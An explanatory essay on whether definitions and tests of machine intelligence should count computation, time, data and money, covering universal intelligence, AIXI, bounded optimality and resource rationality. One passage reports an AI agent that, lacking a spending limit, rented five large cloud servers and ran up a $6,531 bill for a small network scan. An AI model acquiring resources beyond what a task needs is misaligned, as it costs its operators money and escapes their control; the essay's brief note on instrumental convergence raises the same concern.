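# Resource Efficiency in the Definition and Measurement of Machine Intelligence

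## What counts as an agent, a goal and a resource

Machine intelligence has no agreed definition. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and remarked that it is hard to argue that any one of them is objectively correct. The definitions differ on whether to rate a machine only by what it achieves or also by the resources it uses, such as computation, time or training data. The choice affects how researchers test AI systems and how forecasters reason about the computing power and money that AI will use. It also bears on the debate over whether advanced systems would try to acquire resources of their own.

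Two systems might each prove the same difficult theorem equally well in an afternoon, one using a single computer and the other a thousand computers of the same kind. If this pattern held for every problem they were given, would they be equally intelligent? *What is Intelligence?* (2013), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, contains an early version of this case. Large gaps like this occur in practice. In 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model o4-mini reached 21 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, for about five cents a puzzle. An older OpenAI model, o1-pro, got comparable results for roughly eleven dollars a puzzle, about 220 times as much.

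Definitions of intelligence treat resources in three ways. A goal-achievement definition rates a system by how well it achieves goals across environments, regardless of the resources it uses, and so rates the two theorem provers equally. A bounded definition rates a system by how close it comes to the best performance possible on its own machine, so the comparison depends on what the best program could have done with one computer and with a thousand. An efficiency definition rates a system by its results relative to the resources used, and so rates the frugal prover far higher.

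### Agents, goals and programs

An agent is anything we choose to describe by what it perceives and does, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. A chess program is an agent whose environment is the board, the opponent and the clock. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the terms with a Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the environment is the system that tosses the coins and pays out.

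The agent also needs a goal. A machine, like a dog, may not understand instructions, so Legg and Hutter use a reward, a number that arrives with each observation and indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and an experimenter can pose almost any task by changing what earns reward. In the coin game, the reward is a dollar or nothing.

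A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. With two fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. This wins half the rounds and earns an average of 50 cents a round, compared with 25 cents for always guessing zero or always guessing two. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, guessing two heads wins 64 percent of rounds, and a player who keeps count will notice and switch to that guess.

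A utility function plays a similar role from outside the agent by assigning a number to a whole course of events. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian treat it as a statement of the designer's problem, which the agent need not contain. In one of their examples, the designers of a mail-sorting machine want letters in the right bins, few rejects and no jams, and a utility function combines these aims into one number.

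It can be unclear whether a system has a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but is that its goal or only something it does? Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains agents by reward), discussed the thermostat in a 2016 essay. According to Matuschak's summary in *Rich Sutton*, his answer is that having a goal depends partly on the observer, who should credit a system with a goal when that is a useful way to understand its behaviour.

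A policy specifies what an agent does but not how. The program is the set of instructions that produces the actions, and the machine is the hardware that runs it, with a certain speed and amount of memory. Many programs can produce the same policy, and a program's policy can change with the machine it runs on. In the coin game, a one-line program can answer "one" in every round, while another program might simulate ten million tosses before each guess and arrive at the same answer. On a fast computer, the two programs produce the same policy. On a slow computer, the second is still calculating when the coins settle, so it makes no guess and wins nothing. Russell and Subramanian make the point with tournament chess, where a program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best moves but run out of time and lose.

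The two theorem provers, like the two coin programs on a fast computer, behave the same outwardly. An observer can distinguish them only by examining the programs and the machines.

### Internal and external resources

Internal resources are the computation, memory, time, energy and training data that a system uses to think and learn. Every real agent has a limited supply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. Checking only 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would involve about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years.

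External resources are things in the world that a system can use to carry out its plans, such as money, machines, materials and influence over people. Informal definitions of intelligence often fail to exclude them. Legg and Hutter's informal definition, for example, equates intelligence with an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The online essay *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* points out that a gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase that ability without making anyone cleverer. One reader replied that the money is part of the environment, since an agent that moves to a different environment keeps its reasoning ability but not its bank balance. The essay's author accepted that this works for Legg and Hutter's formal definition, which compares algorithms, but was less sure about human beings, whose strength and charm seem as much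 a part of them as their reasoning ability.

The same essay has a rough rule for distinguishing intelligence from wealth: intelligence helps an agent choose its plans as well as carry them out, while wealth mainly helps it carry them out. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had included a similar restriction when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition that appears in Legg and Hutter's collection.

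Even so, the line between external and internal resources blurs, because money buys computation. Cawley (2026) reported in October, in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*, on a software developer's account of one month's spending on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of their models. Ten million dollars in a bank is an external resource, but it becomes an internal one when it is spent on a model's thinking.

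An agent with access to a payment account can make this exchange on its own. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes an agent whose operator told it to scan a hobbyists' computer network in May 2026. The agent had no spending limit and needed no human approval. It rented five large servers from Amazon, each with 48 virtual processors, and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have handled. Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894.

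Each of those rented servers can run either the network scan, which is part of carrying out a plan, or another copy of the model, which is thinking. So it helps to sort resources by their use at the time. A processor is an internal resource while a system uses it to think or learn, and an external one while it serves as equipment or is available to rent.

### The cost of building and the cost of running

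Building a modern AI system consists largely of training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model, and running the model adds a further cost for every question.

The five cents a puzzle for o4-mini is a running cost and excludes what OpenAI spent on training. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports the cost of training instead. The developer, mvakde, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and it scored 44 percent on the benchmark's public puzzles. The model also does some of its learning during the test, so training and running partly overlap.

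Anyone who combines the costs of training and use in a single figure has to decide how many uses to divide the training cost by. A training run of $1 million adds $100,000 to the cost of each task if the system performs ten tasks, and ten cents if it performs ten million. The same decision can reverse the comparison between the theorem provers. The one that needed only an afternoon on a single computer may have had a thousand times as much training as the other, so that most of the work was already done.

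### Definitions and tests

A definition of intelligence states what the word refers to, while a test is a procedure that gives a result for an actual system in a reasonable time. The psychologist Edwin Boring merged the two in 1923 by defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, but most writers on machine intelligence treat them as separate.

The public often takes Alan Turing's imitation game, which is a test, for a definition of intelligence. A machine passes if human judges, conversing with it by text, cannot distinguish it from a person. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), notes that Turing considered passing sufficient but not necessary for thinking, since a machine that fails may still think in some way very different from ours. Legg and Hutter's formal measure, universal intelligence, is an exact definition that lacks a ready test. Its formula includes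 a quantity that no computer can calculate in general, and Legg and Hutter described converting the definition into a workable test as the central challenge for future work.

A test also has to set a resource budget, which a definition of intelligence can leave open. In December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, published two scores for OpenAI's model o3. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives 75.7 percent for a run within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5 percent for a run with much more computation. An evaluator who reports only one of these scores has chosen a budget, whatever their definition of intelligence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots score against cost per task, and the stated reason is that true intelligence means solving problems efficiently and with minimal resources.

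### What a definition is for

Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people already use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how to use it. The dictionary definition of AI is roughly "what AI researchers have been doing". That is good enough for a reviewer deciding whether a submission falls within a journal's scope. Wang thinks it would lead to chaos as the working definition of a research project, because AI researchers have been doing so many different things.

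Wang judges working definitions by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew up for the concept of probability: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the same four. The criteria can conflict. For example, zoologists' concept of a fish departs from the older everyday concept by excluding whales, but is more fruitful as a result. Carnap thought one could ask whether a proposed definition is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another, but saw little sense in asking whether it is right or wrong. Wang adds that researchers tend to agree on the criteria but disagree on how much weight each deserves.

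How satisfactory a definition is depends on its purpose. A legislator drafting a law on AI needs a boundary for classifying systems, while a laboratory comparing two models needs a way to rank them. Chen's account of Carnap shows that a ranking can use a comparative concept, such as "warmer", or a quantitative one, such as temperature in degrees. A definition might therefore allow us to judge one system more intelligent than another without giving any meaning to "twice as intelligent".

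An engineer wants a definition of intelligence that can serve as a design target. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls looking for a definition "that would necessarily have a solution" and settling on the best program that a given finite machine can run. Russell and Subramanian had earlier made the general point that the property researchers choose to study determines the nature of their field.

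People also use definitions to predict behaviour, such as whether a system could do an accountant's job or what it would do with a hundred times the budget. A definition can serve one of these purposes and fail another. For example, measuring results per dollar helps a firm choose between two systems that can both keep its books, but a bank's security staff cannot infer from that measure whether either system could break in if someone funded it well enough.

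Prediction also differs from the other purposes in that facts about the system decide the answer. What the two theorem provers would do with more money does not depend on which one people call more intelligent. The best-known prediction about AI and resources is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including acquiring resources. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to run a factory could both make use of more computers and money.

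## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments

The best-known formal version of the goal-achievement definition is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It rates an agent by the reward it can expect across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

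Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is how well the agent π does in it, and K(μ) is how complex the environment is. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all environments.

### Value in one environment

Each round brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the value V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect if the rounds go on forever.

Legg and Hutter had to decide how to compare early rewards with late ones. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, averaging 0.2 per round, and then gets 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the explorer is behind by 36 to about 90, but after 1,000 rounds it is ahead by 936 to about 900. Researchers often handle this by discounting future rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts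 and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V then lies between 0 and 1, and each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

### Complexity and weight

The sum covers all computable environments, such as chess and the Two Coins Game, meaning those for which a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Because there are infinitely many, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to set the weights. For example, if an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but we consider it intelligent to prefer the simpler pattern. If simple environments have more weight, agents that share this preference will do better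 on average.

K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, measures how simple the environment is by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so an environment of complexity 10 has a weight of about one thousandth and one of complexity 20 has a weight of about one millionth.

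A complex environment can still be easy. For example, if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, an agent that does nothing will get a perfect score.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5. Agent A does well in the two simpler ones and badly in the third, while agent B is mediocre in the simpler ones and perfect in the third.

| Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | A's value | A's weighted value | B's value | B's weighted value |
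|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.0031 | 1.0 | 0.0313 |
| Total | | | 0.341 | | 0.219 |

A is more intelligent by this measure, although B would score slightly higher if all three environments counted equally. The totals would stay the same even if A needed a million times as much computation as B.

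Simple environments dominate the full sum as well. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95 percent of the weight, so a genius who was poor at simple things would score badly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a similar criticism: almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine the score. Some imbalance of this kind is unavoidable. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that longer programs make harder tests and arguably deserve more weight, but infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they eventually shrink towards zero.

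The weighting produces a sensible order among simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A basic learner that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit some pattern in many environments. It scores higher still if it also remembers earlier rounds and plans a step ahead.

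### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this sum, and called it AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and initially assigns simpler hypotheses higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then considers every possible future under every remaining hypothesis, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

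AIXI can still fail in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Every "Yes" wins the note, until the thirteenth "Yes", when the questioner shoots the player. An intelligent player will have noticed the pattern by then, answer "Yes" and die, while a less intelligent player who has missed it may answer "No" and live. AIXI still has the highest possible score because it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward given what it has seen, averaged over all the environments it might be in.

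No computer can run AIXI, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. Their proof uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. The agent needs only a table of what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise up to a certain round. After that it can do anything, because the remaining rewards barely affect its score. If each round can bring any of four combinations of observation and reward, a table for 100 rounds needs more than 10^60 entries. Nobody could build this table or work out its entries, but an agent that used it would be almost as intelligent as AIXI by this measure.

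### Where resources drop out

The formula has no term for the agent's memory or computation, so such a table can score highly. Legg and Hutter represent the agent only by its policy π, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. They do not restrict how the agent arrives at these probabilities, so π can be a computer program, a person pressing buttons or a function that no computer can calculate.

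The agent and the environment also take turns, so the next observation comes only after the agent has acted, however long that takes. In the Two Coins Game, this means the coins stay in the air until the player has guessed. The program that simulates ten million tosses then scores exactly as well as the one-line program, even on a slow computer. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) describe the extreme case, in which two agents that choose the same actions get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act in practice.

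We could try to account for thinking time by letting the environment continue while the agent thinks, and recording "no action" for each round it misses. But we would have to decide how long a round lasts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that a round of a few seconds would suit humans, while other agents might need rounds of a nanosecond or a thousand years.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition because they do not regard efficiency as part of what intelligence means. They note that agents score higher if they learn quickly from past data, and say that such an agent could be called "data efficient". Learning speed affects the score because an agent loses reward while it is still learning. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct action in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. An agent that is right from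 the start receives 1 in total, while one that is wrong for the first three rounds and right from then on receives 1/8.

This applies only to what the agent learns during the measurement. The formula takes π as it is at the first round, regardless of how much data its developers used to produce it. Two systems that now play a game in the same way get equal scores, even if one learned it from a thousand examples and the other from a billion.

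### Why wealth does not count as intelligence

Giving an agent a billion dollars seems to increase its intelligence under Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but not under the formula. An agent carries only π from one environment to another, so its bank balance is part of the environment. If an environment provides a billion dollars at the start, every agent measured there gets it, and their scores can differ only because of what they do with the money.

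Physical strength is part of the environment for the same reason. Knowledge is part of the agent, even when it is much less useful than money, because an agent that knows the dates of the American presidents will answer some questions differently. Charm includes knowing what to say, which is part of π, as well as looks and voice, which are part of the environment. The division is less clear when an agent earns money in an environment and uses it to rent computers there, because some of its thinking then happens outside π.

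We give every agent the same starting money in a given environment, but we don't limit how much computation it uses. A faster processor or a larger memory can therefore raise an agent's score if it leads to better actions, and we don't penalize the agent for using it.

### What the formula leaves undetermined

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can calculate K in general. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can identify which. Legg and Hutter compare this problem with the definition of a random sequence as one without significant regularity. No set of tests can check for every regularity, but we would not want to redefine randomness as passing a particular set of tests, because someone could then construct a patterned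 sequence that passed them all.

A more serious problem is that K depends on the programming language or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs the programs. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. This change hardly matters when we measure the complexity of very long strings, but a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. In the example with three environments, if a different machine swapped the complexities of the simplest and the most complex, B would then lead by 0.328 to 0.166.

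Hibbard shows that we can design a machine that runs an environment of our choice when given the one-bit program "1" and requires a long string of zeros before any other program. Our chosen environment then has half of all the possible weight, and the others together have as little as we like. If we chose chess, Deep Blue would rank among the most intelligent agents possible.

Even AIXI's top ranking depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment in which the first action a given AIXI would choose leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the machine used for scoring gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to zero. They also show that some machine would give a nearly perfect score to an agent that does nothing. Experience may not correct for a bad choice of AIXI's own reference machine.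 If that machine makes it probable that leaving some routine leads to zero reward forever, AIXI may never leave the routine and so never find out that the danger was imaginary. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call some of them unnatural. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and they describe a failed attempt to define one mathematically. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference for highly capable agents. We can only check this empirically, by choosing a machine and running a test.

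### How time limits return in tests

Legg and Veness (2011) built a test that approximates the universal intelligence measure. They randomly generated programs in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, to serve as environments. Choosing symbols at random produces short programs more often than long ones, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate their Kolmogorov complexity, K. An agent plays each environment for a fixed number of rounds, and its score is its average reward.

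Some random programs never finish, so Legg and Veness limited each environment, though not the agent, to 1,000 computation steps per round. They discarded any environment that needed more, and about 90 percent stayed within the limit.

With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents finished in the expected order, from lowest to highest: an agent that acted at random, which scored zero; one that tracked only the average reward for each action; three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method; and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. Changes to BF, such as a different number of symbols, left the results much the same. This gives some support to the view that the choice among simple machines is not critical, though Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine.

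The results depended on how much experience and computation the agents had. With fewer rounds to learn from, every learning agent scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. MC-AIXI also scored consistently higher when it simulated more possible futures before each action. It already needed much more computation than the other agents, but its score did not reflect this.

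Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that also accounted for the agent's speed. Ignoring how much computation an agent uses, they argue, makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because trying every possibility in turn becomes an acceptable method. A test must also finish at some point, whether the subject is as slow as an ape or as fast as a computer program.

The obvious ways of including time in an agent's score are easy to exploit. If we count the total reward earned in a minute, a very fast agent that is barely better than random can win by taking millions of actions. Schaul and colleagues call such agents "hyperactive". If we average the reward per action instead, an agent can act at random until its average happens to be positive and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore drop an agent's most recent rewards from the average while it sits idle, so that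 the score of an agent that stops for good falls to zero.

The proposed test is an anytime test, meaning that the examiner can stop it at any moment and get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the environments are balanced so that random actions earn zero on average. The test begins with an environment of complexity 1 and a time slot of one microsecond. After each environment, the slot grows by half, and the complexity level rises or falls in proportion to the reward, by up to half. No environment appears twice. The final score is the average reward over all the environments. The test measures an environment's complexity by adding the length of its program to the logarithm of its slowest response time, so slower environments count as more complex.

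A person could do nothing useful in the first 35 rounds, because the slot stays below one second. Those rounds take about three seconds altogether. A five-minute test has time for 46 complete rounds, so a person would score about zero in three quarters of them, while a fast and capable program could earn rewards almost from the beginning. In a much longer test, the early zeros would affect the average less, so speed would count for less.

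Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version on humans and programs in 2011, using environments with only three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness report that the humans did no better than a basic form of Q-learning. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) concludes from the results that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". Legg and Veness suspect that the environments caused the problem, because their simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people.

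## Intelligence as the best use of a limited machine

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment doesn't change while the agent computes its next action. A bounded definition starts from a particular machine in a world that changes as the machine computes. The best-known version is bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian set out in 1995. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that performs best among all the programs its machine can run. Russell and Subramanian write more about rationality than intelligence, but Chater notes in *Foundations of Rationality* (2025) that people sometimes use the two words interchangeably. They propose bounded optimality as the proper goal for anyone building intelligent systems.

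### Four standards of rationality

They compare bounded optimality with three other standards. Tournament chess, with its clock, shows the differences well.

An agent has perfect rationality if, at every moment, it takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. A perfectly rational chess program would always play the move that earns it the most points on average against its opponents, and play it in time. The standard does not account for the computation needed to find the move. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) gives an example from the statistician I. J. Good, in which a perfectly rational person would bet any amount of money on the correct millionth digit of π, because the digit follows from mathematics the person already accepts. No real agent can meet this standard except in trivial environments.

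An agent is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that was right when it began to think. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, although it may take 10^50 times too long. An essay on the website Edge gives the more urgent example of deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car, which isn't very useful if the decision takes more than a few seconds. According to Russell and Subramanian, AI researchers had mostly designed calculatively rational programs and then looked for shortcuts to make them fast enough. The two suspected that such designs were a poor place to start.

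An agent with metalevel rationality makes each decision by carrying out the series of computations that leads to the best result, taking into account the time they use. A chess program with a fixed time for each move would examine the positions that lead it to the best move it could find in that time. But choosing which positions to examine is another computation, often harder than choosing the move itself. The program would then have to decide how long to spend on that choice, how long to spend on deciding that, and so on without end.

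Bounded optimality applies to the program as a whole. A program is boundedly optimal if it would get the best results of any program over all the games it might play on this computer, with the clock running.

### The best program a machine can run

Suppose a designer has a machine M and a set of environments in which it might work. Each environment E has a probability p(E). Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of what happens when program l runs on machine M in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is the one, among all those that M can run, with the highest value of

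Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

This sum resembles universal intelligence, with the designer's probabilities in place of the weights 2^(−K). But V now depends on a program and a machine instead of a policy. The machine carries out a limited number of instructions in each time step, and if the program hasn't reached a decision before the step ends, the agent may do nothing in that step. Slow thinking therefore lowers the score without a separate penalty for using resources.

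A finite machine always has at least one bounded-optimal program, because it can hold only a finite number of programs. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, which is 2^26 bits. It can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them cannot play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian do not identify which one.

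The regress stops because the standard applies only once, to the program. A program may decide how long to think by using a fixed rule, a rough estimate or an elaborate calculation, and its score already reflects the time this decision takes. For example, a chess program that always looks six moves ahead will think too little in some positions and too much in others. It could still be the best program for its machine if every program that adjusts its search more carefully loses too much time doing so.

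Icard answers the regress similarly, by treating the standard as one that an outside observer applies to the agent. The agent doesn't have to calculate the best way to think, or even try to think that way. An observer might conclude that in some situations the agent would do best not to deliberate at all, and an agent with the right habits would skip deliberation in those situations without first considering whether to.

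A designer, a learning process or evolution still has to find the program. Icard acknowledges that finding it can be as hard as the task it is meant to perform, and that evolution may be no better at this than a designer. A bounded-optimal program for chess on the eight-megabyte computer exists, but we might never find it, or recognise it if we did. The definition also doesn't account for the time and effort spent on the search. If one team takes ten years to find the best program and another guesses it in an afternoon, their machines are equally bounded-optimal.

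### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian found the best program for a simple kind of machine. The machine has a few rules, each of which takes a certain time to run and then recommends an action. A rule's quality is the expected reward of the action it recommends. A program is a sequence of rules, which the machine runs in order. When the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has finished.

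If the machine knows the deadline, the best program is the single best rule that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second has a fixed cost, it is the rule with the highest quality after subtracting that cost. An unknown deadline is more complicated, and Russell and Subramanian illustrate it with three rules:

- Rule 1 has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds.
- Rule 2 has a quality of 0.5 and takes 5 seconds.
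- Rule 3 has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds.

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Rule 2 has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, so a program that runs only rule 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Rule 3 produces better actions but has only a 30 percent chance of finishing, so a program that runs only rule 3 scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Running all three rules in order lets the machine have an answer early and improve it later, but it scores the same as running rule 2 alone. Rule 1 would finish after 2 seconds and rule 2 after 7, but rule 3 would need until 14 seconds and never finish. The deadline has a 50 percent chance of falling between 2 and 7 seconds and a 30 percent chance of falling later, so the program scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the highest score any program for this machine can get.

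On a machine twice as fast, rule 2 would have a 75 percent chance of finishing and score 0.375, while rule 3 would have a 65 percent chance and score 0.455. On a machine half as fast, only rule 1 could finish before the last possible deadline.

| Program | Half speed | Original speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 alone | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Rule 2 alone | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Rule 3 alone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
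| Rules 1, 2 and 3 in order | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.435 |
| Best possible score | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.455 |

Each machine has a different best rule, and no sequence of rules is best on all three machines. A small change in speed can change the order. Rule 3 overtakes rule 2 once the machine is more than 20 percent faster than the original. Which of these programs is better therefore depends on which machine will run it.

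In this example, quality rises in proportion to run time, so running a quick rule first never beats the best single rule. A quick first rule does help when the first few seconds of computation add more quality than later ones. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that could use any of 40 neural networks to read addresses. The slower networks were more accurate, but the improvement levelled off. At the most productive rate, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network with no extra computing power.

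### Allowing for a faster machine

Finding the best program is much harder when the machine is more complicated. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times as fast as any other program does on the original machine. One version requires this in the worst case, with the same k for all environments above some level of complexity. Another requires it for the average score.

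Computer scientists allow the same kind of slack when they compare algorithms. They consider it a real advance if the time to sort n items grows in proportion to n log n instead of n², but they usually ignore an improvement that only makes every sort twice as fast.

In the deadline example, a program must match 0.25, the best score on the original machine. Rule 3 alone could do so on a machine about 9 percent faster, so it meets the average version of the standard with a k of about 1.09. Rule 1 alone cannot meet it with any k, because its score would stay below 0.2 on a machine of any speed. The looser standard therefore allows for slowness but still excludes programs that cannot find good actions at any speed.

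Russell and Subramanian use this slack to build a program that can cope with any pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing at first, runs rule 1 twice and then runs rule 3. On the original machine it scores only 0.16, since rule 3 would finish after 11 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, whenever the deadline falls, it has an answer at least as good as the best program would have on the original machine. They prove that a factor of four is enough in general if each component program is the best for its own deadline and the machine receives a signal when time is up.

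The definition doesn't limit the size of k, although Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with such a program only if k were not enormous. One of the two theorem provers described earlier needs a thousand computers to match what the other does with one. If the more efficient prover is bounded-optimal on its single computer, and a thousand computers count as one machine that is a thousand times as fast, then the other prover is asymptotically bounded-optimal with a k of 1,000. The looser standard therefore allows the whole difference between them as a constant factor.

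### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Bounded optimality takes the machine as given and counts the time spent thinking only if it affects the results. Resource rationality also puts a price on the thinking. In Icard's formulation, the value of a program is

V(l) = U(l) − C(l)

where U(l) is how well program l performs and C(l) is the cost of the computational resources it uses. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. The best mental strategy is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected cost of the time and mental effort it takes.

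The deadline example shows the effect of the extra term. On the original machine, running rule 2 and then starting rule 3 scores 0.25, the same as rule 2 alone, because rule 3 never finishes. Both programs are bounded-optimal. But the longer program keeps the processor busy until the deadline, for 5 seconds on average, while rule 2 alone runs for 3.75 seconds on average. If each second of computing lowers the score by 0.01, rule 2 alone scores 0.2125 and the longer program scores 0.2.

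If each second a rule runs subtracts 0.05 from its value, rule 1 becomes the best choice, with a net value of 0.07 compared with 0.0625 for rule 2. If each second subtracts 0.1, every rule has a negative net value, and the best program runs none of them.

These prices are invented. To set real ones, we can follow Icard in treating the cost of a resource as an opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the agent could have done with it. If we could list every possible use of the agent's time and energy, we could look for the best way to divide them up and wouldn't need a separate cost. But some resources have too many uses to list. The energy that supports one thought, for example, could support almost anything else a brain does. Researchers therefore measure how much of the resource a program uses and multiply by a fixed price.

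Resource rationality therefore requires more information than bounded optimality does. We may be able to work out from a computer's specifications how long rule 2 will take, but not how much reward a second of computing is worth. Two people who agree about everything the machine does could still disagree about which program is resource-rational if one of them has more urgent uses for it.

Icard also allows a simpler approach that rules out all programs that exceed a fixed resource limit and ignores differences in resource use among the rest. One special case is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's idea from the 1950s that an agent should take the first option that is good enough.

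### Testing resource rationality on people

Lieder and Griffiths describe an experiment in which people chose between bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. The participants knew how likely each colour was, but had to click on each payoff to see it. A computer calculated the strategy with the best trade-off between winnings and effort. When the stakes were small and one colour was much more likely than the others, the best strategy was to look only at that colour's payoffs and stop at the first one that was high enough. Nobody had described this strategy before, and a follow-up experiment confirmed that people use it for this kind of problem.

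Researchers also compared people's planning with the optimal strategy. People achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55 percent of the time. In many cases, departing from that strategy apparently worsens the trade-off only slightly, so we can't infer from a good score that someone is planning optimally.

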